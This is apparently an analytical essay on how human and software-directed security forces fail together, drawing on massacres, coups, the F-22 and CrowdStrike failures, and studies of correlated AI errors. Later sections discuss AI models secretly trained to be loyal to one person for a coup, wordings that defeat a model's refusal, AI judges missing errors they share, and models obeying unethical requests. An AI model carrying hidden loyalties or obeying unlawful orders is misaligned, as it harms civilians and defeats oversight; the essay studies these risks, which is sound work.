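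The same difficulty exists between units. Suppose a ruler can ask one unit after another until one agrees, and each refuses independently with the same probability:

| Chance that each unit refuses | Chance of finding a willing unit: 1 available | 5 available | 20 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Practically certain |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |

If each unit independently has a nine-in-ten chance of refusing an order to kill, a ruler with twenty units to choose from will usually find one that obeys. If the units always made the same choice, the ruler would fail nine times in ten. Independent refusals are therefore a poor defence against a massacre that needs few killers, just as they are against a coup that needs few battalions.

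Refusals sometimes delayed the killing. Sibille's company did not kill the Jews in its area that October, but German forces and local police killed most of the Jews in eastern Belarus within about a year. Two weeks of relative calm in Butare could have saved many people if there had been somewhere to escape to, but many who had fled to Butare died when the massacres began.

People who obstructed the killing could achieve more than those who only stayed out of it. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. A few members of the company refused to shoot, but the others kept killing. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. He then reported the killings by radio and to his superiors, and the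 task force's commander ordered the company to stop.

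## How do forces directed by software fail?

At Józefów and My Lai, a few men behaved differently from the rest of their unit, but copies of a computer program don't vary in this way. If a weapon's software mistakes a certain kind of bus for a tank, every weapon running that software has the same fault. Scharre warns that large numbers of an army's autonomous weapons could therefore fail at the same time because of hacking, enemy deception, software errors or unexpected interactions with their surroundings.

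But copies that share a flaw don't necessarily fail together, because a flaw does no harm until something triggers it. Two drones over different streets receive different images. Motors wear out and lenses get dirty at different times on different machines. Some machines run an older version because they missed an update. Many AI models also choose their outputs partly at random, so two copies may respond differently to the same instruction.

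Suppose 1,000 drones run the same software, which has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a flaw. Each drone flies once a day on its own route. If the flaw exists, it makes a drone crash on 1 flight in 100, so about ten drones crash each day and the rest come home. These crashes still aren't independent. Before the first flight, the chance that the flaw will make a given drone crash that day is 1 in 1,000. Once the flaw has caused one crash, we know it exists, and the chance for each of the other drones is 1 in 100.

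A shared flaw is most dangerous when all the machines meet its trigger at the same time. Suppose instead that the trigger is a date or a broadcast message, which affects all the drones on the same day, and that such a day comes once in a hundred. The average number of crashes is the same, but on that day the force loses all 1,000 drones.

### Over the Pacific in 2007

On 10 February 2007 a group of F-22s, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, left Hawaii for Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. According to Time, their navigation and communications began to fail about a third of the way through the twelve-hour flight, when they crossed the International Date Line. A retired general said in a CNN interview, reproduced by Defense Industry Daily, that the fuel systems failed too. Rebooting left the computers running the same code in the same place, and Government Executive's *Raptor's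 Roost* (2007) reports that the pilots tried it without success.

CNN, as quoted in the mailing-list post *Crossing International Date line causes F-22 Jet Problems*, reported that six jets had the problem, while iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* reported twelve. Time blames the change of date, but iTnews considers the sudden change in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east a more likely cause. Neither the Air Force nor the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, explained the failure publicly. On either account, every jet had the same flaw, and the same event triggered it in all of them on the same flight.

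The jets got back to Hawaii by following their refuelling tankers, an older type of aircraft that could still navigate. The mix of aircraft gave the formation some protection that F-22s alone would have lacked. Lockheed Martin wrote a fix within 48 hours, and the jets flew to Japan about a week later. Identical software is easier to repair than a demoralised army, because one correction works for every copy.

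### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations install on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the crashed machines included some that hospitals and airlines depended on.

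CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a new feature for detecting attacks, which the company had added to its software in February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the tests and the early updates accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the software never looked it up. The July update was the first to require a particular value. The software then tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

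An automatic checker examined the update before its release. The checker was a separate program from the one that crashed, but it gave no protection because it was also mistakenly written to expect 21 inputs.

Every copy of the new version had carried the flaw for about five months without crashing. The software's record over those months would have made it look very reliable, much as an observer of the hundred battalions might never see a bad month.

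Not every customer's machine crashed. SC Media reports that a machine was at risk only if it ran version 7.11 or later and downloaded the file between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file. Differences in version, timing and operating system limited the damage, although nobody had arranged them for that purpose.

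CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, the number of machines online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. This was close to normal, because the number usually varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

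### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

An army could buy software from several suppliers in the hope that the programs would have different flaws. Engineers tried this with the Airbus A310, whose wing flaps depended on two different programs. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself. This approach works only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

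In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

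Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible cases. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and so did the student with the most experience of such systems. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Since people wrote the programs, the experiment also weakens Scharre's claim that people's differences keep them from making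 the same mistake.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and its designers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

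The agents' most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 were pairs in which both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. But one very bad program produced over half of all the failures by single programs, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. A majority vote can overrule one bad program but not two that share a flaw. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

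Independence between two programs is also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Analysts of armies have the same difficulty, because they see too few crises to estimate how often units fail together.

### Errors that AI models share

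Older automatic weapons such as the Patriot follow rules written by programmers, but newer AI systems learn from examples. ARI, an American advocacy group that favours AI regulation, argued in April 2026 that these systems become unreliable when conditions differ from their training data. For example, a model trained on aerial images of Houston may perform badly over Germany or Russia. If an army moved a thousand copies of a model to a new front, they would all face unfamiliar conditions at once.

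Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, mostly on exam questions rather than military tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often the models had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

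These baselines are rather low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for humans and machines alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how often a given pair should match by chance on each question.

Kim and colleagues found that, in a set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement in their errors by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5 points. More accurate models therefore tend to make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they do make.

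Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree simply because both are right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. A simple version of the measure is:

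(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models' results match on 91 per cent of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

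They also found that AI models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If an army used one AI model to supervise another, both could therefore miss the same mistake, as happened with CrowdStrike's software and its checker.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. By the formula used earlier for blocks of soldiers, six judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about two independent ones. The correlation between leading models and a group of openly available ones was 0.07, but the open models were less accurate.

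As with the twenty battalions, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all the models will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. No vote among the models could have answered those 17 correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 8 per cent, and a few errors in the answer key could account for some of the excess over the prediction.

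Forecasting gives an even higher figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range, however, comes from other research with different questions. Part of the 0.77 may also reflect surprising events rather than similar models, because even careful forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

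The best evidence on copies of the same model comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. A model's answers to a question varied independently around its usual answer, which was often badly wrong. Across all the questions, the correlation between the errors of two copies of one model was 0.91, compared with 0.59 between different models.

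This resembles the dice with good and bad days, except that hard questions replace the bad days. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7 per cent, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent if the answers had varied around the truth. Making the models' choices more random changed the error by about 1 per cent at most. When copies of a model debated a question, their disagreement fell by 93 per cent, but their shared error hardly fell.

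### Copied refusal and copied loyalty

Shared mistakes are nearly always bad for everyone on the side that makes them, but shared refusals can protect civilians. Developers train a model once and copy it onto every machine, so the machines all share whatever it learned about unlawful orders. If developers have trained it to reliably refuse to fire on peaceful crowds, a ruler can't get around one machine's refusal by sending another, the way the Chinese government got around Xu Qinxian's in 1989.

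A model trained to obey one person can be copied just as well as any other. There will then be no one to decline to pass on the order, as Sibille did, and no soldiers to miss on purpose. Forethought describes this danger in its work on coups. Someone with access to the training could also add such a loyalty secretly, and neither the army nor the legislature would know until that person used it.

A refusal shared by every copy of a model may still be fragile. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order 99 times out of 100, and whether it obeys depends only on randomness in how it generates its output. If a ruler gives the order to a hundred copies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will obey. That may be enough if he needs one machine, but not if he needs fifty. If he finds a wording that reliably makes one copy obey, it will probably work on the others too. Whoever controls the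 updates can also retrain the model to obey and install the new version on every machine at once.

A refusal can also be mistaken. If false reports led a model to treat a lawful order to defend a city as unlawful, every copy that received them might refuse. The same uniformity that protected the demonstrators would then harm the city's civilians.

Developers test models for misconduct by putting them in invented situations and counting how often they misbehave. A result such as "3 per cent of scenarios" doesn't reveal whether many copies would misbehave at once. It could mean that any copy has a 3 per cent chance of misbehaving in any situation. It could also mean that every copy always misbehaves in 3 per cent of situations and never in the others. For a force of 1,000 copies that all face the same situation, the difference is enormous:

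| | Chance decides each time | The situation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies that misbehave | 30 | 30 |
| Copies that misbehave in most situations | About 30 | None |
| Chance that all 1,000 misbehave together | Practically zero | 3% |
| Chance of misconduct in both of two runs of a scenario | 0.09% | 3% |

A tester can tell these cases apart by running each scenario many times, but not by running it once. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results are closer to the second case, because the question explained far more of the error than chance did. But they studied estimates rather than misconduct, and a model's response to an order might vary more between runs.

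Testers still can't learn from repeated runs how often the dangerous situations will occur in service. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of a tester's scenarios could encounter one of those scenarios on its first day, or never. During a coup, every copy might receive the same order within minutes, so the whole force's behaviour could depend on one untested scenario.

### Recent failures of military autonomy

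Most known failures of autonomous military machines in 2025 happened in tests and involved only a few machines. In July, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reports that rival companies Saronic and BlackSea built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but he was rescued.

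A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused an almost $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment, so this explanation comes from one anonymous source.

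Another Navy exercise off California, in May 2025, came closer to a mass failure. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reports that more than a dozen drone boats failed while using Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning, according to an extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

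Boats in the same exercise share waves, radio conditions and operators as well as software, so a joint failure doesn't prove that a flaw in Lattice was the cause. But many boats could have shared the configuration problem that the sailors complained about. Reuters also reported in late 2025 that two of Anduril's Altius drones had failed in Air Force tests and that its Ghost drones had suffered setbacks in Ukraine.

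The evidence from combat in 2026 is less clear. American forces used AI to help select targets in the war with Iran, and ARI says these operations produced documented targeting errors. It also says outsiders don't know whether human analysts had the time and ability to check the AI's recommendations. A wrong target could result from old intelligence, a hurried analyst or a model's mistake. Without the records of each strike, we can't tell whether the errors had a common cause, or whether AI was responsible for any of them.

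### Keeping failures apart

After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began to release this kind of update in stages, sending it first to a small group of machines and checking for problems before sending it to more. Customers can also choose when to accept updates. If the July 2024 update had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines that crashed and been stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

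Staging works only if the flaw becomes apparent before the next stage. It would probably have caught the July update, which crashed machines almost at once, but not the February version that contained the original mistake. It would also have missed the F-22s' flaw unless a jet in the first group had crossed the date line. In wartime, staging also makes most of the force wait for an urgent correction.

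An army can also run several different programs, so that a flaw in one disables only part of the force. This makes losing the whole force much less likely but losing some part of it more likely, as with an army divided into blocks. The experiments with separately written programs suggest that the whole force would still fail more often than if the programs failed independently. Mixing suppliers adds more connections that can fail, like those between the drone boats and the outside software.

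Training models on separate data might make their errors less alike, but researchers have little direct evidence that it does. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing a model's basic design may not be enough. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than models from different families, and mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by only 6.6 per cent. No mixture did better than the most accurate model alone. An army would learn less from counting its suppliers than from running its models on the same realistic cases and recording how often they all fail.

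Limits on each machine reduce the harm when many machines fail together, though they don't make failures less correlated. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. A thousand drones with two shots each can't fire more than 2,000 times, whatever is wrong with their software. Armies can also restrict where a weapon operates and for how long. ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. These limits are most useful if they don't depend on the software they are meant to restrain. They would also help if an attacker took over the network that controls the machines.

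Varied software is less attractive when the aim is to make machines refuse unlawful orders, because a ruler with several independent models, like one with several independent units, is more likely to find one that obeys. An army might therefore use different target-recognition software in different machines but put the same rule against unlawful orders in all of them. The whole force would then depend on that rule being right and on nobody being able to remove it.

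## How do the failures of human and software-directed forces compare?

Software could help a security force hit the wrong target less often and still make its worst failures more severe. A comparison therefore must cover how often units fail, how closely their failures are linked, how fast failure spreads, how much warning there is, what triggers failure and how long recovery takes. In this table, D marks entries based on data and R marks those based on reasoning. Most of the data on software come from civilian systems and laboratory tests, so they are only a rough guide to how a software-directed force would fail.

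| Failure | Force | Average rate | Correlation | Speed | Warning | Trigger | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken action | Human | Above the best models' in some image tests (D) | Moderate on the same image (D) | One crew at a time (R) | Tired or hurried crews (R) | Confusing sights, bad training (R) | Retraining each person (R) |
| Mistaken action | Software | Low in familiar conditions (D) | High between models, near total between copies (D) | As fast as machines fire (R) | Often none (D) | Unfamiliar conditions, an update (D) | One correction for all (D) |
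| Refusal | Human | Low on most days (D) | High in a crisis (D) | Hours to weeks (D) | Complaints, but hidden views (D) | Orders to shoot, a weak ruler (D) | Concessions, punishment (D) |
| Refusal | Software | Depends on training (R) | Near total in one model (R) | At once (R) | Only if testers try the order (R) | Wording or situation (R) | Retraining (R) |
| Collapse | Human | Rare (D) | High (D) | Days to weeks (D) | Months of shortages (D) | A lost ally, a defeat (D) | Years, if ever (D) |
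| Collapse | Software | Unknown | High if units share software (D) | Minutes (D) | Little (D) | A faulty update (D) | Days (D) |
| Wrongful obedience | Human | Often most of a unit (D) | High under one commander (D) | As fast as orders travel (D) | Little (R) | A superior's order (D) | A counter-order, a new commander (D) |
| Wrongful obedience | Software | High in tests of cheating (D) | Near total in one model (R) | At once (R) | None if loyalty is secret (R) | An order from its controller (R) | Retraining, if its controller agrees (R) |

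Human and software-directed forces differ most when they collapse. Afghan soldiers went unpaid for months before their army dissolved, and Iraq's army needed three years to retake Mosul. CrowdStrike's update crashed machines without warning. Nearly all of them were working again ten days later, but the technicians who repaired them were not under fire.

Scharre illustrates the danger of slow correction with two weapons that home in on enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, then dive into a radar that nobody specifically chose. If both had the same flaw in their targeting software, an operator who saw one hit the wrong object could stop launching more, but might have no way to recall the Harpy drones already in the air.

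### Twenty units with one program or two

Suppose a ruler replaces the twenty battalions from the earlier example with twenty units of machines. Each battalion refused an order with probability 0.05. If all the machines run one program, which fails entirely with probability 0.05, there is a 5 per cent chance that all twenty units fail. If ten units run one program and ten run another, and the programs fail independently, the chance that at least one program fails is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. The chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent.

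| Units that fail | People, independent | People, with shocks | One program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 40% | 5% | 9.75% |
| At least ten | 1 in 90 million | 3% | 5% | 9.75% |
| At least eleven | 1 in 1.9 billion | 3% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All twenty | Practically never | 0.4% | 5% | 0.25% |

In every column, one unit fails per occasion on average. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the four forces are equally dangerous in the long run. They differ only if some number of failures is a disaster in itself, and their ranking then depends on that number. For a ruler who would fall if ten units refused, the force with two programs is the most dangerous. If it would take eleven refusals, the same force is about twelve times safer than the human force with shocks.

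Human forces subject to shocks and forces directed by the two programs have the same average correlation between units, about 0.47, but their chances of losing ten or more units differ by a factor of three.

The results depend just as much on the inputs. If shocks struck the human force on 5 per cent of occasions instead of 3, with the same average rate of refusal, that force would lose ten or more battalions as often as the force with one program. If the program failed only 1 per cent of the time, its force would lose ten or more units less often than the human force with shocks, but it would still lose all twenty more often.

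If the table instead describes units that agree to fire on a crowd, a ruler who needs only one such unit will find one 64 per cent of the time when human units decide independently, but 5 per cent of the time when every unit runs the same program.

### How alike are people's mistakes?

Scharre's claim that people rarely make the same mistake together is easiest to test with pictures, because researchers can show the same picture to many observers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with image-recognition networks. In one test, ten people saw each of 1,280 pictures for a fifth of a second and chose among sixteen categories. The pictures were deliberately confusing, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another.

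The researchers used a score that equals the correlation from the dice example when two observers are equally accurate. It averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.711 between two networks with different designs. If two observers each get 10 per cent of pictures wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of pictures. A correlation of 0.331 raises this to about 4 per cent, and one of 0.711 to about 7.4 per cent. Two copies of a network that always gives the same output for the same picture would both be wrong on 10 per cent.

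The difference between people and machines is real but smaller than Scharre's argument suggests, because people looking at the same thing make many of the same mistakes. Soldiers across a battlefield probably avoid making the same mistakes more because they are looking at different things than because they have different minds, and copies of a program can also benefit from looking at different things.

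Those networks are now old. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 newer and older models on silhouettes of objects, using earlier responses from ten people. The agreement between two people's errors averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Some pairs of people therefore made nearly independent errors, while others made errors more alike than those of the two networks from 2020. The study compared models with people rather than with one another, so it doesn't show whether the newest models still share more mistakes than people do. The newest models' results on exam questions suggest they share many.

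Machines may also make fewer mistakes than people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested models and people on pictures distorted in ways that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The best model was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best person and 47 per cent for the average person.

But an average can hide a serious weakness. One model, BEiT-v2, was right about 70 per cent of the time when a checkerboard covered the picture. When circles, stars and other shapes covered it, the model was right only 12 per cent of the time, while the average person was right 34 per cent of the time. An army that had tested this model only on checkerboards would have thought it better than its soldiers. None of the pictures were of battlefields, so the results show how errors can cluster but not how often an army would hit the wrong target.

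### Injustice or the ruler's prospects

Human soldiers might still be safer than machines if they refuse orders because the orders are wrong. But if they refuse mainly when a ruler looks weak, their consciences would do little to protect the public from a strong ruler.

In cases where most of a force behaved alike, its members tended to kill civilians for a ruler who looked secure and to stop resisting an armed attack on one who looked doomed. This suggests that injustice is not the main cause of refusal. Battalion 101 carried out a massacre in 1942 for a regime that looked strong. Afghan soldiers in 2021 and Syrian soldiers in 2024 left their posts when ordered to resist attackers who seemed certain to win. Moral objections clearly moved some people, such as Xu Qinxian and many of the Syrian deserters of 2012, but they mostly left or stood aside without taking their units with them.

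These are selected cases, and soldiers who run from an attack are also saving their own lives. A survey allows a closer test. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, used Facebook advertisements to reach 2,235 current and former members of the Algerian forces during the mass protests of 2019 and 2020. Grewal asked them whether the military would obey or refuse an order to repress the protesters. About 74 per cent expected it to refuse, and 10.5 per cent expected it to obey.

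Some respondents first read a short reminder, chosen at random, about the protests or foreign reactions to them. Grewal also compared respondents by their existing opinions:

| Reminder or opinion | Change in expected restraint, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Thought the protests were entirely nonviolent | +10 |
| Read the chant that the army and people are brothers | +10 among conscripts, −8 among volunteers |
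| Read that Russia, the army's main supplier, was concerned about the protests | −7 |
| Read that the United Nations supported a democratic transition | No clear effect |
| Opposed the army's coup of 1992, which led to civil war | +5 |

Officers, but not soldiers, also became less likely to expect restraint after reading that the opposition wanted democratic control of the military, which threatened officers' power. Injustice, self-interest and the regime's prospects therefore all seem to matter, and none matters far more than the others.

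The evidence for injustice is weaker than it looks in the table. Grewal could not randomly assign opinions about the protests, and respondents who sympathised with the protesters may have been more likely both to call them peaceful and to expect restraint. The effect of nonviolence was about 35 points among senior officers, but the sample included only 70 of them. Grewal had predicted a larger effect for them because violence gives officers who want to protect their privileges an excuse for a crackdown. If that is right, peaceful protest works partly by removing that excuse.

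The effect of the reminder about Russia fits the idea that soldiers' loyalty depends on the ruler's prospects, but they may simply have worried about their supply of weapons. The survey also measured what respondents expected of others, and the army never received the order to fire.

The chant is a rare example of diversity working as Scharre hopes. The same message moved conscripts and volunteers in opposite directions, so an army with both would be less likely to respond uniformly. Protesters who want the whole army to refuse might prefer it to consist only of conscripts.

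Other researchers give more weight to the ruler's chances of staying in power. In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, Nepstad (2013) identified whether troops benefit from the regime and whether foreign reactions make it look fragile as especially strong influences on mutiny. According to Dahl and colleagues, the earlier evidence that nonviolence increases defection is limited and mixed.

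Thinking about the law seems to change what soldiers say they would do. The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 818 American troops, only 9 per cent of whom said they would obey any order. Yet when asked whether they would drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent of troops who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the survey, calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would disobey in practice, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

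A reminder that moves opinion by 13 points is a shared cause if every unit hears it. A legal briefing could make refusals more likely throughout an army, and a speech about bombed cities could make obedience more likely.

The evidence fits the view that injustice gives soldiers a reason to look for a way out, while their beliefs about the ruler's future affect whether many of them take it at once. Software would change the role of both motives. A model that its developers had trained to refuse could do so however secure the ruler looked, since the threat of prison would not deter it. But a model trained to obey could go on shooting for a ruler whom human soldiers would already have abandoned, since the threat of punishment by the next government would not deter it either.

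### Obedience in people and machines

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares how often people and AI models obey when someone asks them to cheat on their behalf, though it did not test requests for violence. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people complied with fully unethical instructions 25 to 40 per cent of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied 58 to 98 per cent of the time.

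These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The people in the experiments had no commander to fear and no comrades to let down. The men at Józefów had both, and Browning estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the battalion became killers. The difference in human obedience between these two settings was larger than the difference between people and machines in the experiments, so a single figure for human or machine obedience would be of little use.

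Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' compliance by prohibiting the specific form of cheating, but this usually didn't eliminate it. General appeals to honesty were less effective. A rule for military machines might likewise have to name the forbidden act, and a ruler could try to get around it by calling peaceful demonstrators armed rioters. Soldiers can fall for the same lie, but those facing the crowd may see that it is false.

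Machines that do nothing can allow a coup to succeed. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who helped write Forethought's study of coups, describes a force in which 10 per cent of the machines are secretly loyal to a plotter. If the other 90 per cent are designed to stay passive in a constitutional crisis, the plotter can win. Human officers also often wait to see who is winning, but at least some may resist, whereas a rule of passivity would hold back every machine that followed it.

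Davidson also thinks that having several arms suppliers helps protect against coups, because the suppliers would have to conspire and would still need soldiers to use the weapons. If a single AI project supplied the software for all of an army's autonomous weapons, it would not need the help of other suppliers or soldiers.

### People who rely on the same software

Armies are likely to combine people and machines long before they replace people with machines. Requiring a person's approval for each target can prevent a run of mistakes, but if every crew relies on the same software, that software becomes a new common cause of their errors.

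Suppose each of twenty crews, working without software, misidentifies a target 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The army then gives them all the same recognition program. The program is right 98 per cent of the time, and in those cases only one crew in 200 still gets the target wrong. It is wrong the other 2 per cent of the time, and each crew then has an 80 per cent chance of believing it. The average rate of mistakes falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the chance that ten or more crews make the mistake at once rises from 1 in 90 million to about 1 in 50.

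Most commanders would accept this trade-off if a mistake meant a wasted missile, but they might not if ten mistakes at once could start a war. They could reduce the danger by having each crew record its own judgment before seeing the program's output, or by keeping a few crews that don't use the program.

A person's approval is most useful when the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose each misjudges 10 per cent of targets. The person will catch nine out of ten of the machine's mistakes if their errors are independent, but fewer than half if their errors are as similar as those of two people in Athreya and Malladi's data. Four models in that study were more accurate than people and made errors that resembled people's as closely as one person's resemble another's. Most of the other accurate models made errors less like people's, which would make them better suited to human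 supervision.

Shared software could also cause human units to refuse orders or collapse. If one system handled an army's pay, maps and messages, a fault in it could leave every battalion unpaid, lost and out of contact in the same week. Soldiers might also misread what the machines were doing. A garrison whose drones all landed because of a bad update could conclude that the government had abandoned it, as some soldiers in Mosul reportedly did when they saw their generals' convoy.

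Obedient machines might make soldiers more obedient too. Suppose a ruler needs three loyal units out of ten to survive, and three consist of machines that always obey. Even if all seven human units refuse, the ruler will stay in power and can punish them. Soldiers who know this have much less reason to refuse, so the machines could keep the whole army obedient without being used against it.

### What a fair comparison would need

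A force directed mainly by software has probably never faced an uprising. Robot armies did not yet exist when Davidson spoke to AXRP in August 2025. Governments rely on police and soldiers to control crowds, and existing autonomous weapons mostly attack military targets and need people to arm, launch and repair them. A government that used such machines against its own population would have reasons to hide how they behaved, so the lack of a public record is weaker evidence than it would be for civilian software.

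A fair comparison would start with both kinds of force in the same situation. Researchers would need to count failures on every occasion and record the sequence in which units failed and what each unit knew about the others. They would also need to know each machine's software version and each human unit's pay, commander and recent losses. Finally, they would have to record which orders the ruler considered but never gave, since rulers avoid orders they expect soldiers to refuse.

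Even with perfect records, small differences in the chance of mass failure would be hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,500 occasions for each kind of force to tell a 3 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance. No army could put its soldiers through that many real crises, and although a developer could run a program through that many simulated ones, the simulations might leave out the event that would make it fail.

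Mistaken action is the easiest failure to compare, because human crews and programs can judge the same recorded scenes without anyone getting hurt. Before buying a system, an army could run this test on scenes from the places where it expects to fight. It could count how often at least half of the crews misjudge the same scene when they have the program's help and when they don't.
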